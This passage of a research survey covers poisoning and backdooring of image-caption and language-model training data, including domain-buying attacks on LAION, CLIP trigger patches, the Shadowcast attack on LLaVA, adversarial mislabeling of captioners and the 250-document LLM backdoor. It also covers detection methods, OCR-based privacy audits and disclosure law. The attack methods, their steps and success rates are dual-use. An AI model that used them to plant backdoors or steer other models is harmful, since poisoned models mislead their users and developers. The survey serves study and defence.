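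Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, measured how many images an attacker could take over in this way.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | At least 0.05% |
| LAION-2B (English) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | At least 0.01% |
| CC12M | 12 million | 1.19% | At least 0.12% |
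| OBELICS | 353 million | 0.09% | At least 0.01% |
| MMC4-FF, a version of MMC4 | 375 million | 0.14% | At least 0.01% |

For LAION-400M, spending $1,000 on expired domains would have given an attacker control of about 200,000 images, and $60 a year would have been enough to control about 40,000. New datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day of its release in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that cost less than $1,000 in total.

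The researchers bought some of these domains, logged the requests, and returned an error instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

### 1,000 images in LAION-400M

Carlini and colleagues simulated the attack on their own copy of LAION-400M to test whether controlling the images alone is enough. They chose ten ImageNet categories that appeared in the captions of images on domains that could be bought. They replaced 1,000 of those images (0.00025% of the dataset), left every caption unchanged, and trained a CLIP model on the result.

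The attack made the model put a chosen image in the wrong category 60% of the time. This figure is rough because the researchers trained a single model with ten target categories. In a second test, they tried to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, flag a harmless picture as sexual or otherwise unsafe. This worked more than 90% of the time with 1,000 replaced images. Despite the rough figure, the work answers an objection to earlier poisoning research, which had assumed that the attacker could also write the captions.

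Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already done this and found none. In CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million image-caption pairs, one domain fitted the pattern of a new owner and changed images. A domain squatter had bought it, and every image request returned an advertisement. The squatter does not seem to have meant to poison the dataset, but anyone downloading CC3M would have received advertisements paired with captions written for other images.

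Images also change without a change of owner. By April 2022, about 175 million LAION-400M images no longer closely matched the versions from the dataset's release five months earlier. This count included any image whose CLIP similarity to the earlier version was below 0.99, a strict test that probably caught many resized or re-encoded copies. Even so, an OCR audit of one download doesn't establish what text a later download will contain.

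A cryptographic hash of each image file would reveal whether the image had been replaced. One set of hashes released with LAION-5B covers only the URL and caption text, so it would miss a changed image. After the researchers disclosed the problem, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted the integrity checks the researchers had recommended. These checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing, and they don't protect against text that was already in an image when the crawler first found it.

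### New print under an old caption

If someone buys the domain that hosts the robotics flyer and serves a copy with a different slogan, the dataset's index stays the same. The caption is still "robotics conference flyer", and the stored CLIP score and safety tags still describe the old picture. A developer who trusts the index will train on text that the dataset's builders could not have inspected.

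Running the CLIP filter again might not catch the altered flyer, because it is still a flyer for a robotics conference and still matches its caption. A new CLIP score could expose a conventional poisoned pair, such as a photograph of a cat captioned as a basketball, because the image and caption don't match.

This stealth reduces the buyer's influence, because most models learn to match or predict the caption. The buyer could still replace many images whose captions mention robots with versions that have a phrase printed on them. The phrase might then become a cue for robots, much as a Chinese watermark became a cue for cartons, but the model would not be directly trained to produce the phrase.

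That limit disappears when the developer trains on OCR transcripts of the images or on new captions written by another model. It also disappears for image generators, where the picture is the training target. In the closest experiment of this kind, described in *Silent Branding Attack* (2025), researchers blended a logo into some of the images in a dataset and trained text-to-image models on it. A model trained this way can add the logo to a backpack when a user asks only for a backpack on a sunny hill. The attack uses no trigger phrase and aims to make each altered image look unremarkable. Logos often contain letters, but the experiment tested a brand mark rather than a sentence whose meaning matters.

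### Contrastive poisoning since 2021

The basic attack on CLIP dates from 2021. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, let the attacker control both the image and the caption. For a backdoor, the poisoned set is

$$P=\{(x_i\oplus b,\;c_i):c_i\in C\}$$

where each $x_i$ is an ordinary image, $b$ is a small checkerboard patch pasted onto it, and $C$ is a set of captions that mention the target, such as "basketball". To make the model misjudge one particular picture instead, the attacker uses that picture every time and leaves out the patch.

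The captions have to vary. If they were all the same, training could bring the image and caption vectors together by moving the caption's vector, without changing the image encoder. With many different captions, moving the image's vector is simpler.

Three poisoned pairs among the 3 million in CC3M made CLIP give one chosen picture the wrong label 40% of the time. In a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned ones worked 20% of the time. The backdoor needed more poisoned pairs, and 300 of them (0.01% of CC3M) worked about 50% of the time. The model had learned to give the patch more weight than the rest of the image, so adding it to two unrelated pictures raised their similarity from about 0.1 to 0.78.

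Later researchers made the attack stronger. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, reached 100% success with a patch at the same 0.01% rate. *BadCLIP++* (2026) aims for triggers that are harder to see and that survive later fine-tuning. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) poisons CLIP's training captions rather than text inside images, and its attack worked better when combined with poisoned images.

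### Shadowcast and fine-tuning data

Vision-language models can write whole paragraphs, so a poisoner can aim for more than a wrong label. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Shadowcast*, poisoned the data for fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5. To make it mistake Donald Trump for Joe Biden, they took photographs of Biden with honest descriptions and changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice. The changes solve

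$$\min_{x_p}\lVert F(x_p)-F(x_o)\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x_p-x_d\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

where $F$ is a vision encoder, $x_d$ is the photograph of Biden, $x_o$ is one of Trump, and $x_p$ is the altered photograph. To the encoder, $x_p$ resembles Trump, so the model learns to describe Trump's features with Biden's name.

Fifty such pairs, added to 3,500 clean ones, made the model name Biden in more than 95% of its answers about new photographs of Trump. The same number made it confuse a check-engine light with a low-fuel light more than 80% of the time. Other versions of the attack taught it to describe junk food as healthy. The attack usually still worked, though less well, when Xu and colleagues used one model to prepare the images and poisoned another.

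The 50 poisoned images make up 1.4% of a small fine-tuning set, and the same share of LAION-2B would be more than 30 million images. OCR would find nothing in the altered pixels.

Later papers describe other limits of these attacks. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark that poisons about 1% of the data, notes that Shadowcast can only substitute one concept for another. *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) criticizes most attacks of this type for assuming access to a model's internals or changing its training objective.

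*BackdoorVLM* also compares triggers in typed prompts with triggers in images. Typed triggers worked almost every time, while image triggers had success rates from 0% to nearly 100%, depending on the method and the model. It would be interesting to know where printed words fall in that range, since they are text but reach the encoder as pixels.

### Misleading the captioning model

If an attacker pairs a picture of a statue with the caption "cat", recaptioning will usually remove the poison by replacing the caption with an accurate one. But a doctored image might mislead the captioning model into writing the wrong caption itself.

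Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, tested whether an attacker could poison an image generator by causing its training images to be mislabeled. They first surveyed 13 image generators. Three had no public information about their training data or captions. Of the other ten, all eight released since DALL-E 3 in 2023 used a vision-language model to write captions.

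The researchers then made small changes to the pixels of ordinary images so that the captioning model's internal representation of each one was close to that of a different picture. A photograph of a statue still looked like a statue to people, but the captioner described a cat. This worked at least 70% of the time on LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, three open models. When the team trained image generators on the resulting pairs, 94% to 99% of the attacks succeeded. One generator drew sunflowers when asked for a cow. Success rates were also above 73% against commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft, whose internals the team couldn't see.

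Simple image transformations disrupted most of the altered pixels, but the researchers could adapt the attack to survive them. Rebuilding each image with a diffusion model worked better but led to worse captions.

All of these attacks used pixel perturbations, not readable text. If a captioner copies printed words into its captions, attackers might not need such precise changes. In *ROVI* (2025), a dataset project, the captioning model often transcribed text in images, which could introduce misleading categories such as "RUBBISH". The developers used about half of their prompt to tell the model to avoid transcription and speculation. By contrast, the captioner for the image generator Z-Image first reads all the text in a picture and then writes the caption, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

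With a captioner like that, the flyer's new slogan could enter the caption without any hidden perturbation. An instruction printed on the flyer might also change how the captioner describes the rest of the picture. The tiger experiment partly supports this. Llava-72B, the best open model in that study, followed a printed instruction to ignore the picture and say hello, but failed when the instruction was to pretend the tiger was a cat. There is separate evidence that captioners copy print, that print can steer a model's description, and that bad captions can poison a generator. No published study seems to have tested the whole chain with readable text.

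### Readable text as the poison

The nearest published case is in *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024), a paper about removing backdoors. The researchers overlaid the word "Watermarked" in half-transparent red on 2,000 training images and changed their captions to mention a banana. They mixed these with about 398,000 clean pairs from CC3M and fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on the result. When they added the same overlay to new photographs, the ResNet-50 model classified 95.6% of them as "banana", and the ViT-B/32 model 99.8%.

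People can read this trigger, but nothing in the experiment suggests that its meaning mattered. "Watermarked" is unrelated to bananas, and faint coloured stripes worked exactly as well, with 95.6% and 99.8% on the same two models. The experiment used only one word in one typeface, so the model may have learned a red shape. If it had learned the word, the backdoor should also respond to "Watermarked" in blue handwriting, and perhaps to a synonym.

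Singh and colleagues also assumed an attacker who could rewrite captions, and they poisoned 0.5% of a fine-tuning set, fifty times the rate in the 2021 backdoor. Their defence fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs while pushing its outputs away from those it produced when poisoned. This cut the text trigger's success rate to 18.1% on the ResNet-50 and 37.3% on the ViT-B/32, compared with 42.4% and 62.9% under an older defence, CleanCLIP.

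*Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights* (2022) also used meaningful text in training images, but to make a model resist typographic attacks. The model was trained on photographs of scenes with a wrong category name printed on each. It also became more resistant on 110 real photographs of objects beside misleading words, even though the object and scene categories didn't overlap. The wrong words had to be readable for this training to work, and the model learned to discount such words generally. This suggests that text in training images can shape how a model treats writing in general, at least when every image in a training set carries such text.

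Neither experiment uses the meaning of the words to poison a model. No published experiment seems to have put meaningful text into scraped web images, left the captions unchanged, and tested whether a model trained on them learned the content of that text. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists visual patterns as triggers in images, and words, sentences and writing styles as triggers in typed text, but does not list readable text inside an image.

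### 250 documents and 250 images

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested poisoning with plain text rather than images. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had a stretch of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. With 250 of these documents in the training data, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few for the attack to work. The attack didn't require more poisoned documents for the largest model than for the smallest, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

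The number doesn't carry over to 250 flyers, mainly because of the training loss. If $g_1,g_2,\dots$ are the random tokens after the trigger, each poisoned document adds

$$L_{\text{poison}}=-\sum_j\log p_\theta(g_j\mid\text{text before},\text{trigger},g_1,\dots,g_{j-1})$$

The model therefore gets hundreds of training targets that directly teach it what to write after the trigger. If the same document is printed inside an image, the usual loss skips all of those tokens and is computed only on the caption, which in this case doesn't mention gibberish.

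The model must also be able to read the text in the image, which CLIP models learned to do only late in training, and the text must still be legible after the image is resized. A text model has neither problem because it receives the text intact, as tokens, from the first training step.

Results for images don't show that poisoning takes a constant number of examples either. Carlini and Terzis poisoned three image-caption pairs, or one in a million, and succeeded 40% of the time. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or about 2.5 in a million, and succeeded 60% of the time. This looks more like a constant share than a constant number, but the comparison is weak evidence for either pattern because Carlini and colleagues couldn't write the captions and might have succeeded with fewer images.

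Souly and colleagues caution that they tested narrow behaviours, mainly producing gibberish and switching from English to German, and didn't check whether the backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor. Later work also suggests that the figure of 250 poisoned documents depends on the training conditions. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes scaling exponents that vary with the training regime, though its experiments measure loss on clean text, not whether a backdoor works.

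Experiments that plant opinions are a closer parallel to slogans in images than experiments with gibberish are. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes experiments that planted favourable text about one of two things in public discussions, then measured which one a model preferred. In a model with 65 million parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the promoted one from 55.3% to 73.9%. After instruction tuning, the increase shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15% of the effect. The effect of a similar slogan in images would also shrink during instruction tuning, and it would probably be weaker to begin with.

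The 250-document result could apply more directly if a developer ran OCR on scanned pages and added the transcripts to a text corpus. The poison would then be plain text, and the model would learn to predict every word of it. The images would serve only to get the poison past filters that ran before transcription.

### Finding poisoned pairs by their neighbours

Poison in image-caption data can be easy to find. Huang and colleagues start by training a CLIP model on the suspect dataset. They then take random batches of 1,024 images and compare each image's vector with its nearest neighbours in the batch. If $d_k(q)$ is the distance from image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, the simplest version of their density score is

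$$\text{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

where $N_k(q)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours. An image in a typical spot scores about 1. If its neighbours are twice as far away as their own neighbours are, it scores 2. A refinement called DAO raises each ratio to a power that depends on how many dimensions the data seems to have near that neighbour. With three dimensions, the 2 would become 8.

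Poisoned images stand out because the trigger moves them into a separate region of embedding space. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image has about a 90% chance of being the only one in its batch, in which case its nearest neighbours there are clean images some distance away.

The table gives DAO's results on CC3M. An AUC of 50% would be no better than guessing.

| Encoder | Poison | Share poisoned | Attack success | AUC |
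|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Patch, captions changed | 0.01% | 100% | 99.86% |
| ResNet-50 | Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 95.0% | 97.06% |
| ResNet-50 | One chosen image, repeated | 0.01% | 100% | 99.96% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch, captions changed | 0.1% | 99.8% | 95.27% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patch, captions unchanged | 0.07% | 19.0% | 70.82% |
| ViT-B/16 | One chosen image, repeated | 0.01% | 100% | 98.16% |

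The rows with unchanged captions are the most relevant to someone who controls only the pixels. Detection was weaker in those rows for both encoders. The 70.82% is less alarming than it looks because that attack mostly failed, which left less for the score to detect. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 to clean the data even when the final model will have a different encoder.

Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retraining cut the success of most attacks to below 1%, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Removing 1% was enough for the patch attack. The team could download only 2.3 million of CC3M's pairs, so that 1% is 23,000 pairs, of which at most about 230 contained the patch. The method suits a developer who can spare the data, but a person checking the flagged images would find at most about one poisoned example in a hundred. The reported 15 minutes on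 four GPUs also excludes the roughly 100 GPU-hours needed to train the first model.

*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) presents a newer detector and tests how many clean image-caption pairs it would discard to catch every poisoned one. The detector is designed for attacks that add a visual trigger to the image and rewrite the caption from a template, so its design doesn't cover text added to an image whose caption is unchanged.

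### Placeholders and a birthday cake

Huang and colleagues also ran their score on the original CC3M, with no poison added, and looked through the highest-ranked images. Some were placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", which websites serve after deleting a picture. The dataset still had the old captions, which no longer described the images.

In this case, an automated check led researchers to text in scraped images. The placeholders probably stood out because they looked unlike other images. The score didn't depend on reading the sentence, and the researchers read the words themselves.

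The team also found 798 similar pictures with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They made up about 0.03% of the dataset, more than the share needed for a deliberate backdoor. To test for a backdoor, the researchers searched for a small pattern that would make a model link any picture with that caption. One pattern worked on 92.38% of ImageNet test images with their own model, and another worked on 98.92% with a public OpenCLIP model.

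Huang and colleagues conclude that the repeated cake accidentally created a backdoor. The repetition makes that plausible, but the public model was trained on CC12M, while the count of 798 comes from CC3M. This kind of search can also find patterns that exploit a model's general weaknesses. Running the same search for captions that appear only once would show how much of the success came from the repetition.

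### An ordinary flyer with unusual wording

If the encoder can't read the text on the robotics flyer, replacing the slogan with a strange sentence probably won't affect the score much. The new flyer would have the same colours and layout as the old one, so the encoder should place it in nearly the same spot, among other flyers.

The encoders in these tests were probably bad at recognizing text in images. The ResNet-50 models reached about 17% accuracy on ImageNet and most of the ViT-B/16 models about 15%, while the public CLIP models that Park and colleagues tested generally started to recognize text at around 40%. A stronger encoder would be more sensitive to the words, but a rare sentence in small type might still change the image's vector very little.

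If the same sentence appeared on thousands of pictures and the model learned to treat it as a strong cue, those pictures might form a separate cluster, as images with a patch do, which the score could detect. The score is therefore better suited to finding text that has already changed a model than to finding text that someone might object to, such as a private phone number on a single flyer, which would not form a cluster.

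A direct test would take few resources compared with the original experiments. Researchers could rewrite the small print on a few hundred posters in CC3M, leave the captions unchanged, and see how those posters rank. They could also apply the same density score to vectors made from OCR transcripts, where an ordinary layout would no longer hide an odd sentence.

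## What safety filters, dataset audits and published documentation check

Poisoning detectors check for unusual patterns in a dataset, while ordinary safety filters check for particular content, such as slurs, nudity, faces or copies of test images. Whether a filter can catch a slur printed on a flyer depends on its input, which may be the caption, the pixels, or a transcript of the text in the image.

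### Inputs of the safety filters

*DataComp* (2023) describes CommonPool's filters. The builders started with about 16.8 billion image-caption pairs. They checked the captions with Detoxify, a classifier for obscene, threatening or sexually explicit language, and the images with their own classifier for explicit pictures. Together these removed about 19% of the pairs. Another model flagged about 3% as near-copies of the benchmark's test images. Finally, a face detector marked faces so that the download software could blur them.

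Other datasets have overlapping checks. *mOSCAR* (2024) describes a multilingual collection of web pages with their images. Its builders ran detectors for pornography, nudity and child abuse material on the images, removed duplicates, and published face positions so that users could blur the faces. PixelProse is a dataset of images with long machine-written captions. According to *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), its builders checked the images they took from CommonPool with PhotoDNA, a service that recognises known abuse images. The paper also reports that CC12M's builders used Google's commercial detectors for pornographic and profane content on images and alt text.

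LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which has about 5.5 billion image-text pairs and omits the links to suspected child abuse images. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* notes that the release of Re-LAION-5B highlighted the limits of automated filtering.

In the table, "No" means that the published description doesn't give the check that kind of input.

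| Check | Dataset | Caption or page text | Image as a picture | Text in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | CommonPool | Yes | No | No |
| Flagged words | OBELICS | Yes | No | No |
| Pornography and profanity | CC12M | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Inappropriate content | LAION-5B | No | Yes | Perhaps, through CLIP |
| Sexual images | LAION-5B, CommonPool | No | Yes | Perhaps, through CLIP |
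| Sexual images | mOSCAR | No | Yes | No |
| Child abuse images | Re-LAION-5B, mOSCAR, PixelProse | No | Yes | No |
| Faces | CommonPool, mOSCAR | No | Yes | No |
| Repeated address and caption | CommonPool | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated images | mOSCAR | No | Yes | No |
| Copies of test images | CommonPool | No | Yes | No |

None of these descriptions mentions OCR. CC12M's filtering is the most likely to have used it, because a profanity detector for images could work by reading the text in them, but *From Pixels to Prose* doesn't explain how Google's detector works.

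The classifiers for sexual images in LAION-5B and CommonPool may react to text without transcribing it. Both use image vectors from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which did badly in the sticky-note tests because it gave writing so much weight. Schuhmann and colleagues trained LAION's classifier on images whose CLIP vectors were close to those of keywords for categories such as "porn" and "neutral". CommonPool's builders trained theirs on the same data. Such a search can return pictures with the keyword printed on them, so an obscene word on a flyer might raise the flyer's score for sexual content. A harmless word might also lower the score of an explicit picture, much as certain logos made meme classifiers label memes "harmless". Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

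Checks that compare images only with other images can also overlook the text in them. CommonPool's check for benchmark leakage would probably miss a slide that shows a question from a text-only exam, because the slide isn't a near-copy of any test image. A duplicate check might match two copies of the robotics flyer even if their slogans differ, but it would not match two different posters with the same slogan.

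CommonPool includes a cryptographic hash of each image file. If someone changes a slogan in an image, the new file won't match the hash, though the new wording can't be recovered from it. Auditors can also use the hashes to confirm that a later download contains the images whose text they have already checked.

Reports on recent models give less detail. Those on DeepSeek-OCR, Clipstral and Yuan-TecSwin don't mention whether anyone screened the text in the images for safety, which doesn't prove that nobody did.

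### The CommonPool privacy audit

Outside researchers Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) screened the text in a sample of CommonPool for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. Their sample was the benchmark's small version, a random selection of 12.8 million pairs, or 0.1% of the pool. When they downloaded it in April 2025, 21.4% of the image links failed, leaving about 10 million images.

They ran PaddleOCR on the images, then ran Presidio, Microsoft's software for detecting personal information, on both the transcripts and the captions. Presidio uses a model to recognise names, and also matches patterns such as the format of a card number. They also searched for keywords. People then inspected the flagged material, and the audit's findings on documents include only what these reviewers confirmed. The table gives some of Presidio's counts from before that inspection.

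| Type of information | Samples flagged from the caption | Samples flagged from text in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Addresses | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| Demographic details | 86,000 | 240,000 |
| Email addresses | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Government identity numbers | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial account numbers | 1,800 | 1,200 |

Presidio flagged names in two and a half times as many images as captions, and addresses in almost four times as many. Many of these flags are false alarms. They imply that about a third of the downloaded images contain someone's name, which is hard to believe. Even so, a filter that reads only captions would probably miss most of the names and addresses that Presidio could find.

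Captions produced more flags for email addresses and identity numbers. One likely reason is that both follow strict patterns, so a single misread character can keep the software from detecting them. Alt text also often contains file names with long numbers, and Hong and colleagues found that Presidio mistakes random sequences for identity or account numbers.

The manual checks confirmed that images in the pool showed credit cards with full numbers and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. The team doesn't estimate how many of these the whole pool contains. One social security number was in a military document that a social media account in the number holder's name had uploaded. CommonPool had collected the image from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have removed it. "Invoice" was one of the most common words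 in the transcripts, and the team found invoices with customers' names and addresses.

### From 168 résumés to 136,000

To count résumés, Hong and colleagues searched the transcripts for "resume", "curriculum vitae", "cv" and "cover letter". After they excluded images with filler text, 3,770 remained, and they could download 3,634. Of these, 805 were legible documents that didn't clearly describe a fake person. The team then looked for each person online and confirmed 168 matches, accepting a match only if a LinkedIn profile or another page shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a job title, a city or a graduation year.

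Because the sample is a thousandth of the pool, a count of $k$ in the sample gives a range for the whole pool of roughly

$$1000\,(k\pm z\sqrt{k})$$

where $z$ sets the level of confidence. The usual 95% range, with $z=1.96$, starts at about 142,000 for 168 résumés, which is the minimum that the team first reported. The revised paper allows for making several estimates at once, which widens the range to between 136,000 and 200,000.

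Even the upper figure counts only people the team could find online. If all 805 documents described real people, the pool would contain about 805,000 résumés. The keyword search also missed résumés that the software misread or that used other words. A search of the captions found about 14,000 more possible résumés, too many for the team to check.

Most of the 168 confirmed résumés gave contact details, and 112 gave a physical address. Others listed dates of birth, marital status, disabilities or identity numbers. Some also named other people, including referees and the applicant's children. Even if job seekers chose to publish their own details, they could not consent for these other people.

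### Faces hidden and names left visible

The audit also tested the face blurring. DataComp's builders had chosen a detector called SCRFD, which found about 91% of faces in their own test, compared with 94% for Amazon's commercial detector. Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's detector on 100,000 random images and looked at the 1,445 in which it found a face and SCRFD found none. People confirmed human faces in 854 of these, and the rest were drawings or false alarms.

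That scales to between 100 and 119 million images in the pool with faces the software didn't blur. The lower limit was 102 million before the team widened its ranges. Most of the missed faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, so many would be hard to recognise. But the team also found clear ones, including profile pictures in screenshots that gave people's full names.

If the robotics flyer had photographs of its eight speakers, even software with a perfect face detector would blur the faces and leave the names printed underneath.

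Hong and colleagues conclude that automated cleaning can't remove all personal information. The faces it missed support this, but the résumés and bank cards are weaker evidence, because CommonPool's builders didn't use tools that remove strings such as email addresses or social security numbers. The audit therefore found text that nobody had tried to filter out. An automatic search of OCR transcripts found all 168 confirmed résumés, and a filter with the same rule would have removed them all.

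### How much of the text the software could read

To choose an OCR tool, the team transcribed the legible text in 100 random CommonPool images by hand and compared the output of four open-source tools with the transcriptions. Recall is the share of the transcribed words that a tool found, and precision is the share of its output that was correct.

| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR | 56.7% | 68.4% |
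| EasyOCR | 44.2% | 46.9% |
| Tesseract | 18.4% | 17.7% |
| TrOCR | 4.9% | 7.8% |

The best tool missed almost a third of the words, and more than two fifths of its output was wrong. Most of these tools were built for documents or handwriting, while web images include many product photographs and screenshots of varying quality.

The effect on a filter depends on what it looks for. If each word has a 68.4% chance of being read correctly, independently of the others, the chance of reading all of $m$ words is $0.684^m$. That is 47% for a two-word name and 22% for a card number printed in four groups. The chance of reading at least one of $m$ telltale words is

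$$1-(1-0.684)^m$$

or 97% when there are three. Real errors cluster, since a blurred image may lose every word and a sharp one none, so these figures are only a guide. But they suggest that OCR is much better at recognising a type of document than at finding an exact string. A filter for bank cards could look for words such as "valid thru" and remove the whole image, without needing to read the number correctly.

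### Hateful captions and unread screenshots

The best-known audit of hateful content in LAION, *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023), examined only captions. It covered 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. Each was scored with pysentimiento, an open-source classifier that gives separate probabilities for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The main measure was the percentage of captions for which at least one of these probabilities exceeded 0.5.

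That percentage was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger. These averages differ by about 15%, but the paper's headline increase is a more cautious 12% or so, measured from the top of the smaller dataset's confidence range to the bottom of the larger's. The researchers attribute the increase to scale, but they also note that LAION lowered its CLIP-score threshold between the two releases, so size may not be the only cause. They estimate that the larger dataset contains about 8 million such captions.

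The audit also compared the captions with LAION's tags for sexual images. The classifier rated the captions of 6.25% of the images tagged unsafe as probably hateful, compared with 0.24% for images tagged safe. Removing the unsafe images would therefore remove some hateful captions but leave many others, and the researchers recommend filtering both images and text.

That recommendation covers captions and pictures but not the words inside the pictures. Birhane and colleagues did report that an "overwhelming number" of the images they looked at were screenshots. They could not estimate the share because commercial image-analysis services cost too much and they lacked the computing resources to download and process all the images. A screenshot of a social media post can contain the kind of language they were looking for even if its caption says only "screenshot".

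The same measure would work on OCR transcripts. If text in LAION-2B's images were hateful as often as its captions are, about 3.7 million of the 1.08 billion images with text would exceed the threshold. Nobody seems to have measured the true rate, which could be much higher or lower because people write alt text and social media posts for different purposes.

### People and languages that CLIP-score filtering excludes

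*Who's in and who's out?* examined which image-caption pairs survive CLIP-score filtering. It applied the filter to the small version of CommonPool, kept the top 30%, and compared the results by group, using keywords and language detection for captions, face analysis for images, and addresses for websites. The audit searched for words in the captions but not in the images.

Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions that mentioned most other identities. Among images with a single face, the face-analysis software labelled 42% more as male than as female before filtering and 64% more afterwards. These labels are guesses. The audit results also can't show that a person's identity caused an image to fail, because websites with better alt text might have more pictures of certain groups.

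Language made a larger difference. About 36% of captions in the unfiltered sample were in English, and 48% of those passed the filter, compared with 30% of all pairs. An English-only audit will therefore seem more complete on the filtered data than on the pool it came from. Hong and colleagues analyzed only English text, so their résumé count omits many documents in other languages.

Teachers Pay Teachers, where teachers sell classroom materials, is among the websites with the highest pass rates. Many of its images in CommonPool are worksheets, which consist largely of text. Its high pass rate fits the evidence that CLIP scores are higher for images with their captions printed in them, although the audit didn't test that explanation. Stock photo sites also had high pass rates, and some of their images have watermarks.

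The audit also found sexually explicit captions in CommonPool, even though its builders had removed pairs whose captions Detoxify flagged. The researchers took a random set of websites and examined about 4,000 captions from those that Cloudflare, an internet services company, classed as adult or violent. They judged 211 of these captions explicit and estimated that the whole pool contains 6.3 to 7.2 million explicit captions. A filter on OCR transcripts would have the same kind of failures and would also be affected by OCR errors.

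### Published documentation and legal duties

CommonPool's datasheet, a standard document that describes a dataset's contents and origins, states that sensitive data is "highly likely" to be present. People who enter the DataComp benchmark with their own data are asked to list their safety steps, including blurring faces and filtering explicit images and text. Someone who had filtered only the captions could truthfully report filtering the text.

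Two newer rules require companies to publish information about training data. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of generative AI systems. They must disclose, among other things, the types of data in their datasets, whether the data includes personal information, and whether they cleaned or processed it and why. The European Commission's template for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, covers the types of data, the main sources and the measures for removing illegal content. Neither has a separate requirement to report on text in images. A company could respond to both by saying that it applied safety filters to its images, without saying whether those filters could recognize text in them.

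The California question about personal information is still a reason for developers to look. A developer that trained on CommonPool could not answer it reliably from the captions alone, because the audit found many of the résumés and cards by reading the images. The answer also depends on the law's definition of personal information, which excludes some information that people have made public. Hong and colleagues argue that mass scraping can't rely on this exclusion, because the software can't determine whether a person meant to publish something to everyone.

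Data protection law depends less on format. Hong and colleagues explain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information about an identifiable person, even if it came from a public website. A phone number on a flyer is as personal as one in a caption. They also argue that partial anonymisation doesn't take a dataset outside the law, so blurring a face has little legal effect if the person's name remains beside it.

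They want documentation laws to require more, including that developers publicly disclose their filtering tools and measurements of how well those tools work. Developers would then have to describe each filter's input and report its errors, which would show whether it reads text in images.

Outsiders often can't find out what large developers check. Birhane and colleagues criticise Google's papers on ALIGN, Imagen and Parti for leaving out critical details of the training data. Those papers are several years old, but the 2025 survey of image generators by Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues also found some generators with no public information about their training data. Without such details, an outsider can't tell whether a developer has an unusually good filter for text in images or none at all.

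People who want their own data removed also have to find it. LAION's builders offered an online search tool partly for this purpose, but the tool's website is no longer available. Searching a dataset's captions for a name won't find a résumé that shows the name in the image but is captioned "modern CV template". When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible for them.

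### Cost, errors and lost data

Lin and colleagues ran OCR on almost two billion LAION images for a research paper, and Xue and colleagues released transcripts for 200 million images from DataComp-1B. This work weakens the strongest practical objection to reading the text inside scraped images, which is the computation needed to process billions of them. Filtering the transcripts takes comparatively little computation, and CommonPool's builders had already run Detoxify on captions from a set of 16.8 billion pairs.

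An audit also needs far fewer images than a filter does. If a share $p$ of images contains some kind of text and the software recognises a share $r$ of those cases, a random sample of about

$$n\approx\frac{3}{pr}$$

images has a 95% chance of turning up at least one. Take the 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced in LAION-400M, about 2.5 in every million. If OCR could recognise half of them, a sample of 2.4 million would probably include one that it recognised. The hard part would be knowing what to look for. Someone planting a slogan would not label it, and a single odd sentence on a poster may not look suspicious.

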